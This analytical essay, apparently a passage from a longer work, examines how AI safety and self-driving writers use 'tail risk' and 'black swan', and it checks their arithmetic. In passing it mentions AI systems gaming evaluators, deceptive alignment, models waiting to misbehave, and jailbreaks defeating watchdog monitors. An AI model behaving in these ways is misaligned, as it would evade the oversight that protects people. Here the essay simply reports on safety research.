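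According to the model answer, shark attacks are thin-tailed. A shark can't usually attack many people at once, so the deadliest attacks account for only a small share of all victims, and the number of victims in the next attack is roughly predictable. Forest fires are long-tailed, because a forest is highly interconnected and one fire can grow enormously. A few fires may account for most of the area burned, and a guess about the size of the next one could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

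Throughout this answer, "long-tailed" refers to the size of losses, matching its formal use in probability theory. The comparison also separates rarity from severity. Shark attacks are thin-tailed, even though an attack is extremely unlikely for any one swimmer and possibly fatal.

By the same criteria, a misread stop sign is much more like a shark attack than a forest fire. It can kill, but one misreading usually can't hurt many people, and the total harm depends on all such crashes rather than the worst few. The stop-sign example from 2021 would therefore be a poor example of a tail event in the textbook's sense.

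In a chapter summary in *Safety Engineering*, Hendrycks describes tail events as having "low probability but high impact". This is consistent with the shark example if "low probability" refers to the loss rather than the input. In a fat-tailed distribution, the largest losses are always rare compared with small ones, even if a very common input causes them.

The textbook uses the term less strictly in its chapter on individual AI systems, where four headings begin with "Tail Risk". They cover emergent goals, AI systems that game their evaluators, power-seeking, and deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only until it has a chance to do otherwise. Here "tail risk" is a label for alarming scenarios. It can't be a statistical finding, because nobody has a record of losses from such scenarios from which to estimate a tail index.

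### Black swans in safety cases

Other safety writers use "black swan" for something that is both rare and disastrous. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer of advanced AI could make a "safety case", which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It aims to show that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A developer might argue that the system can be trusted because it behaved well in tests, but black swans are one reason this may not be enough.

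Clymer and colleagues define black swans in their summary as "rare inputs that cause AI systems to catastrophically misbehave", but their main text defines a black swan as "a rare but catastrophic failure". Both definitions require rarity and severity, so neither covers a stop sign on a shirt. The summary also requires the input itself to be rare, so only the definition in the main text would cover an ordinary request that led to a disaster once in a billion times, by chance.

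Testers can miss rare failures because a system receives many more inputs in use than in tests. Suppose one input in a million triggers a failure. A developer who tests 100,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but a billion inputs in use will trigger it about a thousand times. This calculation depends only on how often the failure occurs, so it would be the same for a minor failure such as a spelling mistake.

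Clymer and colleagues do not expect developers to find every such input, so they recommend fault tolerance, which means designing a system in which one failure does little damage. Their analogy is a brake cable that may never snap in tests but will eventually snap in some of the many cars sold. Designers can give each wheel its own brakes, so the driver can still stop unless all the brakes fail together. Similarly, a developer could have other models, called watchdogs, check what an AI agent does. In one arrangement, three models would have to misbehave before a catastrophe could happen.

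This is a better response to rare inputs than trying to list them all, because it aims to stop failures from causing losses. If three models each misbehave independently on one input in 1,000, all three will misbehave together on one input in a billion. But if a shared weakness also causes all three to misbehave on one input in 100,000, a billion inputs would include about 10,000 joint failures from that weakness, compared with about one by coincidence.

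Clymer and colleagues ask developers to list possible causes of several models failing together and show that each is unlikely. Their own list includes similar training data, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and models that deliberately wait for a chance to misbehave. In a footnote, they leave out the possibility that a random, natural input affects all the models because their weights are correlated. They expect developers to rule this out easily by training the models to behave differently from one another.

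That footnote covers the most direct route from the long tail of inputs to a catastrophe, and the confidence in it seems premature. Developers can check whether models make different mistakes on the inputs they test, but they can't easily do so for the inputs that matter here, which are too rare to appear in the tests. Models with different training data may also share a weakness if hardly any examples of some category exist anywhere. Clymer and colleagues concede that the arrangement of agent and watchdogs is "particularly dubious", because the models see many of the same inputs.

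Elsewhere they keep frequency and severity fully separate. They advise regulators to set lower limits on the probability of worse outcomes, and they reproduce an International Civil Aviation Organization grid of five likelihood levels by five severity levels.

### A formal definition of a black swan

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, turn the two requirements into mathematics. Their introduction has much the same mixture of examples as the 2021 agenda, including trading systems, COVID-19 and cars in unforeseen road conditions. Their definition is much tighter. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward, which may be negative, at each step. A black swan is a pair made up of a state and an action that meets two conditions:

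- "High-risk": the true loss exceeds the loss that people perceive by more than a set amount, C.
- "Rare": the pair has a small but positive probability, below a set limit, and people treat it as impossible.

Suppose C is 100 and the limit on probability is one in 1,000. An event with a probability of one in 10,000 and a true loss of 1,000 is a black swan if people consider it impossible and estimate the loss at only 800. An equally rare loss of a million is not a black swan if people estimate its size correctly. So "high-risk" in this definition refers to how much people underestimate a loss rather than how large it is.

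This follows from Lee and colleagues' main claim that black swans can come from human misperception even if the world itself does not change. Their example is the bankruptcy of the bank Lehman Brothers. In their account, investors' perception of the bank changed in its last 72 hours, while an official measure of its capacity to absorb losses stayed the same.

The definition states rarity and risk as separate conditions, so it gives no basis for inferring one from the other. It also does not imply that losses are fat-tailed. Lee and colleagues assume that every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, so the loss from a single step cannot exceed R_max. They criticise some methods for relying on the variance of returns, which they say fails to account for fat tails, but losses in their own model can follow a power law only up to a limit.

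### Are black swans inevitable?

Jin and Lee (2025), two of the same researchers, argue in *Position* that AI safety should become "antifragile", Taleb's word for things that improve under stress. They want developers to keep exposing systems to new and difficult situations under controlled conditions and to learn from the failures. Their case rests partly on the bolder claim that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems.

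Jin and Lee say a black swan occurs when an agent's "robustness gap" is large. The agent chooses the plan that looks best according to its own picture of the world, and the gap is the difference between the true value of the best possible plan and the true value of the chosen one. This formal definition doesn't require rarity, so an agent that repeatedly made the same large mistake would satisfy it. In a footnote, however, they describe black swans as "rare, severe, unanticipated".

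The argument for inevitability begins with a theorem that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, "one can construct" a mistaken picture of the world that leads to a catastrophically bad plan. This shows that such a picture is possible, but not that any particular agent has one.

A further result gives a minimum size for the gap. If the agent's estimate of the truly best plan is off by at most ε, its estimate of its chosen plan is off by at least c, and the chosen plan looks better to it than the truly best one by at most δ, then the gap is at least c − (δ + ε). This bound is positive when c is greater than δ + ε.

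Suppose the best plan is worth 100 and the agent values it at 98. The agent prefers another plan, which it values at 99 but which is worth only 49. Here ε is 2, δ is 1 and c is 50, so the gap must be at least 47, and it is 51. The result is correct, but it assumes that the agent has badly overrated its plan. Jin and Lee justify this assumption with the earlier theorem, which shows only that such an error is possible. A positive gap is also not enough for a catastrophe, because the gap may be tiny.

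A footnote gives the lower bound on c as roughly the smallest probability of a catastrophic state multiplied by the amount by which the agent underestimates the loss. If the probability is one in a million and the agent underestimates the loss by 1,000 units, the bound is about 0.001. Rarer catastrophes therefore make the guaranteed error smaller unless the underestimate grows in proportion, much as losses had to rise with rarity in the worked model.

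Jin and Lee have a simpler and better argument that a once-in-a-decade disaster is almost certain to happen eventually. If its chance is 10% each year and the years are independent, it has a 99.5% chance of happening at least once in 50 years. This is a good reason to prepare for disasters that are known to be possible, but it doesn't show that every complex system will eventually have one.

Jin and Lee move from rarity to severity when they discuss language models. Users keep finding new jailbreaks after developers have tested and patched a model, which Jin and Lee say "perfectly illustrates a black swan scenario". These jailbreaks show that testers miss unusual inputs. But Jin and Lee define black swans as catastrophic failures, and they do not say what harm any of the jailbreaks did.

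### Usage in 2026

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes stricter standards of evidence for safety claims and uses "fat-tailed" and "long tail" to describe losses. Navaie writes that safety researchers must bound both the probability and the magnitude of the worst outcomes. He describes the distributions involved as fat-tailed, "sparsely sampled, and partly adversarial", and so treats a shortage of data as a separate difficulty from the size of the losses.

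Navaie also warns that a 0.1% risk of failure "could hide an existential catastrophe". The same rate could also hide a thousand harmless errors, because it doesn't measure how severe the failures are. Navaie rightly advises examining the failures themselves rather than relying on the 99.9% success rate. The claim that the losses are fat-tailed is harder to support. Nobody can estimate a tail index without a record of losses, and Navaie acknowledges that alignment research has no actuarial data on how often failures occur. For now, calling the losses "fat-tailed" is a judgement about how bad things could get.

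Insurers have more reason to distinguish frequency from severity, because they price both. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses per incident seem to be rising. If developers do little about extreme risks, losses "could become heavy-tailed", and a few events would then account for most of the expected cost. Selling more policies would then increase an insurer's exposure faster than its premium income.

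Rising record losses are weak evidence that the tail is getting fatter. With more incidents, the largest one tends to be larger even if the distribution stays the same. If losses have a tail index of 2, a hundred times as many incidents will produce a record about ten times as large. The number of incidents may rise even while incidents per use fall, if total use grows faster than the rate falls. To detect a fatter tail, an insurer would have to compare estimates of the tail index from different years, which requires many large claims.

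*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses "tail" to mean rare harmful answers, rather than rare inputs or large losses. A language model can give different answers to the same request, and the paper estimates the probability that an answer is harmful, which may be small even when the request is common. An automated judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the main experiments count any score of 0.75 or more as harmful. The method can therefore estimate how often harmful answers occur, but not how much damage one would do.

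*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) examines whether an AI system's answers to questions can reveal how it would behave. It uses "tail risks" to mean severe but rare behaviours that may appear in only a few edge cases. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) also required both severity and rarity, equating black swans with "catastrophic tail events" and giving COVID-19 as an example.

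### Sorting the texts

Two hypothetical events help distinguish these uses. A car that brakes gently for a stop sign on a shirt is responding to a rare input, but the loss is small, while an ordinary spark that burns down a forest is a common input that causes an enormous loss.

| Text | Rare input, small loss | Common input, enormous loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | tail event, because unusual | tail event, because extreme |
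| *Tail Events and Black Swans* | no | tail event |
| Navaie | no | tail event |
| *Underwriting the Agent Economy* | no | tail event |
| Clymer and colleagues | no | black swan only if the failure is what must be rare |
| Lee and colleagues | no | black swan only if people thought it impossible and underrated the loss |
| Jin and Lee | not by their definition, but their jailbreak example has no stated loss | black swan if it results from a badly mistaken plan |
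| Angell and colleagues | depends on whether the output counts as harmful | depends on whether the output counts as harmful |

The 2021 agenda and the antifragility paper shift the meaning of "tail" from rarity to severity, the agenda in its sentence about stop signs and the paper in its treatment of jailbreaks. Clymer, Lee, Kolt and the questionnaire paper require both rarity and severity. The textbook's review questions, Navaie and the insurance report distinguish the two, and Angell and colleagues measure only probability. These texts are too few and too varied in purpose to show how common the shift is in AI safety writing.

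Requiring both rarity and extreme harm prevents one meaning of "tail" from being mistaken for the other, but it leaves open how often the two occur together. A developer could accept the definition in *Safety Cases* and still not know whether one in ten rare inputs could cause a catastrophe, or one in ten billion.

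## A forum argument that moves from fire insurance to self-driving cars

Developers usually fix failures as they find them. If only one input in ten billion is dangerous, they may never find it that way. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes the stronger claim that this approach cannot work when most of the value is in the long tail. He posted his argument, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, in spring 2020 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. It begins with a fire insurer, which has trouble with the size of its largest claims, and ends with a self-driving car, which is hard to get right because it can go wrong in so many ways.

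### The insurer's arithmetic

Wentworth's insurer takes in $2.5 million a month. Claims are low in most months but reach about $5 million once a year and about $25 million once a decade. In general, claims of around N million dollars arrive every N^1.5 months. Wentworth concludes that the insurer's expected profit is negative infinity.

The insurer then starts preventing fires. After each big fire, it finds a way to prevent more of that kind. Wentworth assumes that fires of different sizes have different causes, so stopping the yearly fires does little to prevent the once-a-century ones. After a few decades the insurer has eliminated 95% of its fires, and Wentworth says its expected profit is still negative infinity.

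That does not follow, because Wentworth's schedule gives a finite average claim. If the average were infinite, subtracting a finite amount would still leave infinity. But if claims above N million dollars come once every N^1.5 months, the chance of one in a given month is N^(-1.5), so the tail index is 1.5 and the average is finite. Applying the schedule from $1 million upwards, and counting each month's claims as one loss, gives an average of $3 million a month. The insurer therefore loses an average of half a million dollars a month.

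The slip probably comes from confusing the two ways of writing a power law. Wentworth correctly says that the average is infinite if the probability density falls as 1/x^k with 1 < k ≤ 2. But the exponent of the density is one higher than the tail index, as in Newman's figures for wars, so k here is 2.5 rather than 1.5. The value 1.5 would be right if claims within half a million dollars of N million arrived every N^1.5 months, but claims would then exceed $5 million in about nine months out of ten, which contradicts the statement that they are usually low.

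The example would work with a somewhat fatter tail. If claims above N million dollars came every N months, the average would be infinite, and the insurer would face a claim of at least $12 million about once a year and at least $120 million about once a decade. Two commenters objected that no insurer can owe an unlimited amount. One of them suggested a ceiling of $10 billion, for a disaster that burned down every insured building. A ceiling makes the average finite, as in the worked model, but the insurer could still go bankrupt.

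| Claims above N million dollars come every | Ceiling | Average monthly claims | Average without the smallest 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^1.5 months | none | $3.0 million | $1.1 million |
| N months | $10 billion | $10.2 million | $7.2 million |
| N months | none | infinite | infinite |

On Wentworth's own schedule, fixing problems as they come up turns a loss of $0.5 million a month into a profit of $1.4 million. With the fatter tail and a ceiling of $10 billion, the insurer still loses $4.7 million a month after eliminating 95% of its claims. Wentworth's conclusion about the insurer therefore requires a tail index close to 1 or below, up to very large claims, but not infinite losses. The other commenter pointed out that small claims can't establish this, because claims could match a power law in every observed case and still have a hard cutoff.

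Wentworth also says that preventing the smaller fires removes the "warning bells" for the larger ones. A commenter asked why it would if small and large fires have unrelated causes. Small fires could still help an analyst estimate how fast the tail falls, but only if large fires follow the same power law despite having different causes. If the causes are related, preventing small fires might also prevent some large ones.

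### From the size of claims to the number of failures

The car comes from Wentworth's earlier post, "Value of the Long Tail", and needs a human driver to prevent an accident on one trip in a hundred. Wentworth guesses that such a car provides less than 10% of the economic value of a fully self-driving one, and perhaps less than 1%, because somebody still has to sit behind the wheel. "Tail" here refers to the last few failures that keep a human in the job, whether or not those failures are expensive.

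His other example is a mortgage company where he worked, which hoped to automate 90% of its approval conditions. That was feasible, but most loans had some oddity, such as income from a side job, a half-finished roof repair or an ex-spouse on the title. No single oddity was common. If each loan had ten independent conditions and software could handle each with 90% probability, 65% of loans would still need a person.

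*What's Hard About Long Tails?* applies the insurer's lesson to self-driving cars. In the sentence that begins "If we have 100 subsystems", Wentworth switches from the size of losses to the number of failure types. He supposes that any six of these subsystems can interact to cause a new problem, which he says gives 100^6, or a trillion, places where problems can occur. He gives no losses after that. The change is easy to miss because he has just said that "long tails cannot be handled by iterative improvement", which seems to cover both cases.

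A trillion is too high if only the choice of subsystems matters, because 100^6 counts the same set many times in different orders and allows repeats. There are about 1.19 billion different sets of six among 100 subsystems. That is still far too many for engineers to fix one at a time, since even at a thousand fixes a day they would need more than 3,000 years.

A more serious objection came from a commenter who wrote that a large number of possible failures "doesn’t make them likely, just numerous". According to this commenter, the failures of a car that is safe on 99% of trips are more like mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. The gain from each fix depends on how unevenly failures are spread across the possible types. The next table assumes that there are 1.19 billion types and that each fix completely eliminates one type and no others.

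| Frequency of failures of each type | Failures eliminated by fixing the million commonest types | Fixes needed to eliminate 99% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| the same for all types | 0.08% | 1.18 billion |
| proportional to 1/rank | 67% | 960 million |
| proportional to 1/rank² | over 99.999% | 61 |

Wentworth's claim that engineers could work for millions of hours without noticeable progress fits the top row. In the middle row, they would make good progress and then slow down badly. In the bottom row, they could fix nearly everything in a few months. Determining which row describes a real car requires a record of how often each type of failure occurs, because multiplying subsystems together can't show this.

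The table is also based on the assumption that each fix helps with only one type. Wentworth makes the same assumption when he says that patching one problem won't fix the others. But some fixes are more general. In the comments, Wentworth notes that human drivers have backup rules such as "don't hit things", which work even if the driver has misidentified the thing. One such rule could cover millions of combinations of subsystems. The commenter with the bicycle example agreed that general solutions are better, but thought that fixing problems one at a time might still produce a car that drives better than people do.

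### The author's correction

Wentworth distinguishes the two tails in a later comment. He agrees that the size of events is usually bounded and says he wrote the second half of the post for that reason. He writes that long-tail problems mostly come from the "aggregate frequency of individually rare events, rather than the magnitude of the events". He makes an exception for existential risks, which threaten human extinction or similarly permanent disasters.

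This comment deserves more weight than the insurance example because in it the author explains what he meant. It makes the car a separate argument that reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. The insurer's fixes fail because a few enormous claims dominate the total, while the car's fixes fail, if they do, because each removes a tiny share of the failures. If all the car's failures cause about the same harm, eliminating 67% of them eliminates 67% of the harm, whereas an insurer with infinite expected losses could eliminate 95% of its claims and still have infinite expected losses.

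The severity of failures still matters to the car argument, as an exchange about software shows. Wentworth suggested that people almost never make complex software highly reliable by starting with something buggy and fixing it until the problems stop. Another commenter replied that the big technology companies do build extremely complex software this way, and make a lot of money from it. Wentworth agreed, but said that if even one in a hundred of their bugs killed somebody, lawsuits would have put them out of business years ago. A long list of rare bugs that would be tolerable in an office program is therefore unacceptable in a car, where a bug can kill someone.

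Someone else asked about trading bots, and the reply described Knight Capital, once the largest high-frequency trader in US shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release connected the real market to a component that generated random test orders. Fixing the problem took about 45 minutes, and the company did not survive. Here an unusual error caused an extreme loss, but the loss was so large because the program could keep trading. A cap on spending, which follows from Taleb's advice, could have limited the loss.

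### A reliability threshold

The commenter who defended the technology companies was almost certainly Rohin Shah. The commenter recalls suggesting testing and reversible actions in the discussion of Wentworth's *Alignment as Translation*. In his Alignment Newsletter of April 2020, Shah writes that he would prefer an "undo button" if the problem in that post were the main source of AI risk. At least one comment on the long-tails post dates from 25 April 2020. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) lists him as a PhD student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

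Shah doubted that a power law was the right model. He suggested that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate falls below some threshold. A product might win 1% of its potential market if it fails 0.1% of the time, 50% if it fails 0.01% of the time, and 99% if it fails 0.001% of the time. Rare failures can matter this much even when they aren't dangerous. Shah said he wouldn't use Google Docs if it had a 0.1% chance of failing to save his work.

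Wentworth replied that Shah had put the point much better than he had in his own head. But accepting the point weakens Wentworth's conclusion, because Shah's thresholds vary between industries, and ordinary testing and fixing may be enough in some of them. Cutting the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.001% means eliminating 99% of failures, which takes 61 fixes in the bottom row of the table and 960 million in the middle row. Fixing problems one at a time might therefore make one product profitable but never get another to market, even if both have a billion possible failures.

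Another reader doubted that economic value and risk should have the same tail. Wentworth answered that liability law often links them by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but can't when nobody knows about a risk. A company could therefore reach the threshold for profit while a very rare and very harmful failure remained possible.

### The existential-risk exception

The method of fixing problems as they appear would fail in an existential catastrophe because nobody could fix anything afterwards. This reason is simpler because it doesn't depend on a power law or a billion types of failure, but it does assume that no earlier, survivable failure would have led developers to a fix that prevented the catastrophe.

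Shah argued that such a catastrophe would probably not come from a long tail of mistakes. He expected AI systems to make dumb mistakes, some of which might kill people, but he thought it very hard to cause an existential catastrophe by accident and that an AI system would have to be trying to cause one. Since the system could not have learned from a previous one, it would need to be very good at generalising, which means applying what it has learned to new situations. Shah reasoned that a system that good would also handle rare situations well, or at least learn from them as they came up.

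Shah himself raised the main objection, that a system's capabilities might generalise to new situations while its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what people want, did not. He found this plausible but not very persuasive, because people can usually explain a task to someone else, who then does it without too many mistakes. Wentworth thought the objection was roughly right. He argued that a system with unlimited data and computing power could predict the world almost perfectly by tracking its microscopic state, but would still need to be told what people want.

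*Alignment as Translation* explains why it might be hard to tell an AI system what we want. A perfect model of molecules contains no ready-made idea of a tree, so someone has to translate human concepts into the system's terms. The system could learn to do this itself, but the instruction to learn would also need translating. Wentworth expects a long tail of cases in which the translation goes wrong. Shah strongly agreed that this is a good reason to work on AI safety, but said it shows only that nobody can be confident things will go well. Wentworth put the chance that advanced AI turns out aligned by default at 20% or more.

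They had already disagreed about accidents in the comments on that post. Wentworth described an AI system that pursues no goal of its own but can make large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop it, for instance by designing and printing a deadly virus. He wrote that the result would not be good if the system did unexpected things as often as the AI of 2020 did. Shah proposed making such systems slow and their actions reversible, which he thought would eliminate about 95% of the problems. Wentworth replied that the remaining 5% might still be deadly and too rare to show up in tests. The example of the insurer that prevents 95% of its fires and is no better off looks like a version of this dispute.

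Shah hoped to use the first, mostly safe system to help build a better one, reducing the risk from 5% of its original level to 1% and eventually to almost nothing. Wentworth compared this to using a 95% accurate dictionary to ask a Korean-speaking friend for help. If the request contains a mistranslation, the dictionary can't be used to find it. Shah's plan therefore needs an independent way to detect errors, and each error must be survivable.

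The danger in Wentworth's example comes from what the system can do and how fast it can act. Misunderstanding a common instruction could be just as deadly as misunderstanding a strange one. Rare misunderstandings are more worrying only because testers are likely to catch the common ones first. That is a reason to expect the catastrophic failures that remain after testing to be rare, but not a reason to expect most rare failures to be catastrophic.

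## Koopman's calculation of rare surprises in self-driving tests

Whether engineers can make a car safe by fixing failures one at a time depends on how many types of failure there are and how often each occurs. Wentworth had no figures for either. Two years earlier, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had worked through a hypothetical example in which he measured everything in miles, which testers can count.

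In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman considers a car that has a critical mishap once every 100 million miles. Checking that rate takes 300 million to 1 billion miles of driving, and a billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Koopman then asks what a developer would gain by driving that far and fixing every "surprise", his word for a dangerous situation that the designers did not foresee.

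### A billion miles for two fleets

Suppose two fleets each meet a surprise once every million miles. One faces 100 kinds of surprise, and each kind occurs once every 100 million miles. The other faces 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles. Over a billion test miles, both fleets will meet about 1,000 surprises.

In the fleet with 100 kinds of surprise, each kind appears about ten times. If surprises arrive independently, the chance that all 100 kinds appear at least once is 99.5%, so engineers who fix every surprise they see will probably have fixed all 100 kinds.

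In the 100,000-kind fleet, each kind has only a 1% chance of appearing. The 1,000 surprises belong to about 995 different kinds, which leaves some 99,000 kinds unseen. The engineers fix all 995, ten times as many as their colleagues fixed, but the fleet still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles, an improvement of 1%.

If a kind of surprise occurs on average once every m miles, the probability that it doesn't appear in T miles of testing is e^(-T/m). Testing is likely to reveal it when T is several times m, but unlikely to when T is much smaller than m. Koopman calls the resulting limit the heavy tail ceiling.

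These fleets are extreme cases because all the kinds of surprise in each one are equally common. Koopman's slide on the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), a post on his blog, suggests a mixture in which a few common edge cases cause 90% of the problems and a great many rare ones cause the other 10%. The last row of the table shows such a fleet.

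| Kinds of surprise | Miles per surprise before testing | Miles per surprise after a billion test miles | Test miles needed to reach 100 million miles per surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, each once per 100 million miles | 1 million | 22 billion | 0.46 billion |
| 100,000, each once per 100 billion miles | 1 million | 1.01 million | 461 billion |
| 90 of the common kinds and 10,000 of the rare ones | 1 million | 10.1 million | 230 billion |

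The mixed fleet improves tenfold and then barely improves further. A second billion miles of driving would raise the average distance between surprises only from 10.1 to 10.2 million miles. Its developers could easily assume that the early progress would continue.

A large enough fleet could drive the distances in the last column. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, according to *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), so a system running in every American car would cover 461 billion miles in about two months. But someone has to encounter each kind of surprise before engineers can fix it, and the fleet facing 100,000 kinds would need about 99,000 of these encounters.

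Simulation does not solve this problem. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a developer who collects 100 million miles of road data and uses them to simulate 10 billion miles. An event that happens once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the road data, which would leave the simulator with no record of it to replay. They conclude that developers will have to launch while still uncertain, with a reasonable expectation of safety, then watch near misses closely and correct their causes.

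The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that every fix works and causes no new problems. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, so test miles driven before the fix provide little evidence that the updated system is safe.

### How harmful the surprises have to be

The figure of 1.01 million miles doesn't measure how much harm the surprises cause. If every surprise only made the car wait too long at a junction, few people would care about the ceiling. Average American drivers have about 1.9 crashes per million miles, by Liu and Feng's figures, so if every surprise caused one ordinary crash, the fleet with 100,000 kinds of surprise would have about half as many crashes from surprises as human drivers have from all causes. In 2016 someone died on American roads about once every 85 million miles,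 so if every surprise killed one person, the fleet would be about 84 times as deadly as human drivers.

So the argument requires many kinds of surprise, and enough average harm per surprise that one every million miles is unacceptable. It doesn't require any single crash to be enormous. In the fleet where every surprise kills exactly one person, severity has no tail, but testing fails just as badly.

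Koopman usually states the danger as a separate assumption. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, the abstract of his original paper refers to "many rare but dangerous events". In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe a heavy tail as many hazards that each arrive very rarely. They define risk separately, as a combination of the probability of a loss and how much its consequences matter to the people affected.

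Larger losses come from surprises that affect many cars at once. Koopman, Kane and Black give blizzards, leap seconds and Halloween costumes as examples. Developers who fix problems as they appear assume that a fault will do little damage before the repair is ready. But if a thousand cars meet their first Halloween on the same evening, all of them may fail before anyone has started on a fix. This is called a common-cause failure, and it could happen even if the fleet faced only one kind of surprise.

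### Estimating what testers have not seen

Developers don't know how many kinds of surprise exist, so they can't look up their fleet in Koopman's example. They can, however, estimate the unseen share, which is the probability that the next surprise belongs to a kind absent from the data so far. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the standard method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

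unseen share ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations.

Suppose testers log 20 surprises. Seven involve loose tarpaulins, five escaped farm animals and four unlit roadworks. The other four are things seen only once: a fallen power line, a horse-drawn hearse, a sofa and a parade float. Since four of the 20 are one-offs, the next surprise has about a 20% chance of being something new.

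If any given surprise in the log had come last, its kind would have been new only if it appeared nowhere else in the log. That is true of the four one-offs, which make up 20% of the surprises. The method works because the next surprise, if it arises under the same conditions as the previous ones, has the same 20% chance of being new. With so few observations, the estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points.

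The method would distinguish Koopman's fleets long before the end of the test. After 100 million miles, each fleet has logged about 100 surprises. About 37 of them are one-offs in the 100-kind fleet, compared with nearly all of them in the 100,000-kind fleet. After a billion miles, the 100,000-kind fleet has about 990 one-offs. Dividing a billion miles by 990 gives one new kind of surprise every 1.01 million miles. This matches Koopman's result without using the number of kinds. The method requires testers to keep logging repeats of surprises they have already fixed.

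*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), another post on Koopman's blog, recommends a related but simpler measure, the rate at which surprises arrive. If testers meet one every hour, passengers should expect about the same after launch. A low rate is reassuring only if testers are actively looking for surprises, which includes investigating odd behaviour that did no harm. They also have to leave ordinary software bugs out of the count, where the designers knew what the car should do but built it wrongly.

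Both measures depend on future driving being like past driving. *Coverage Driven Metrics* describes a test car that went to Australia and misjudged its distance from kangaroos because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. Testers could not have predicted this error from a log of American driving, even one full of repeats.

The unseen share also depends on how finely testers divide the categories. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the Good-Turing approach to categories that have some examples but too few for reliable performance. They applied it to recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 categories, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. With the finer categories, a larger share of the same data fell into categories with too few examples. A developer who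 logs "animal on road" will likewise get a lower estimate of the unseen share than one who logs each species.

None of these estimates measures harm. The sofa and the power line each count once, even though hitting the power line may be much worse. Pal and colleagues therefore define a second version that weights each category's probability by its consequences. Testers could estimate this in much the same way, by adding up the losses from the one-offs and dividing by the number of observations. If the four one-offs cost £8,000 in total, kinds not yet seen would add about £400 to the expected cost of the next surprise. This works well if losses fall within a fairly narrow range. If they are fat-tailed, the costliest kinds have probably not happened yet, and the estimate will usually be too low.

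### Jackpots and edge cases

The 2018 calculation depends only on frequencies, while the lottery comparison in Koopman's 2026 essay is about the size of a prize. A ticket for Powerball, a US lottery, has about a 1 in 292 million chance of winning the grand prize. Koopman notes that a driver who bought three tickets for every mile would be roughly as likely to win it as to die in a crash.

A jackpot is a poor illustration of the "huge numbers of rare events" facing the fleet with 100,000 kinds of surprise, because there is only one grand prize and everyone knows about it before buying a ticket. A closer match is a raffle with 100,000 different prizes of similar value, in which almost every winner gets something nobody has won before. The jackpot comparison also wrongly implies that whatever is too rare to appear in the data must be the largest outcome.

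Koopman's practical advice separates rarity from severity. He holds that risk matters more than frequency, so engineers must prepare for a rare event if it could be severe. He adds that "Getting lucky doesn't scale," so a dangerous event is still a safety problem when nobody happens to get hurt.

He also objects to companies and their supporters who dismiss an embarrassing incident as a rare edge case. In his calculation, the fleet that faces 100,000 kinds of surprise meets each kind only once every 100 billion miles. The company could truthfully call each incident extraordinarily rare and still have an incident every million miles.

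The excuse depends on a common definition of "edge case". Tech Brew (2026) calls such events "by definition, unexpected and rare", and gives the example of someone carrying a disco ball down the street. Koopman, Kane and Black also defined edge cases by rarity in 2019. In the 2026 essay, Koopman instead counts anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. High-visibility vests are an edge case for a car whose developers avoided roadworks when collecting data. This definition is more useful to engineers because they can search a dataset more easily than they can list everything on the road. It also doesn't depend on severity, so ice cream vans in winter qualify too.

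The definition becomes circular when Koopman adds that any mistake not caused by faulty equipment is, by definition, an edge case. This rules out a car failing at something it has seen many times. Yet Koopman also reports that extra training may not fix a problem, and cites an unsuccessful attempt to teach robotaxis to stop for school buses. If a car still fails after engineers have added plenty of examples, a shortage of examples is no longer a good explanation. Koopman suspects the cause is the design of systems that learn the whole driving task at once.

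Koopman doubts that developers will collect enough rare events in the foreseeable future and thinks robotaxis will keep needing remote human assistants. An assistant can handle a situation nobody foresaw, but only if the car detects that it needs help and there is time to give it. Many cars may also call at once, such as during a power cut. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis normally needs one minute of help an hour. On average, 17 assistants will be busy, so a staff of 30 would normally be enough. But if all 1,000 cars call at once, the last will wait about half an hour.

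### The "curse of rarity"

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, think the term "long-tail challenge" has confused the discussion. They write that people use it in a "handwaving manner", without a formal definition, and that the shape of the distribution is not essential. In their view, the difficulty is that safety-critical events are rare and that driving involves a vast number of variables, including weather, road layout and how other people behave. Almost all driving data therefore contain very little information about safety-critical events. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer such events to learn from.

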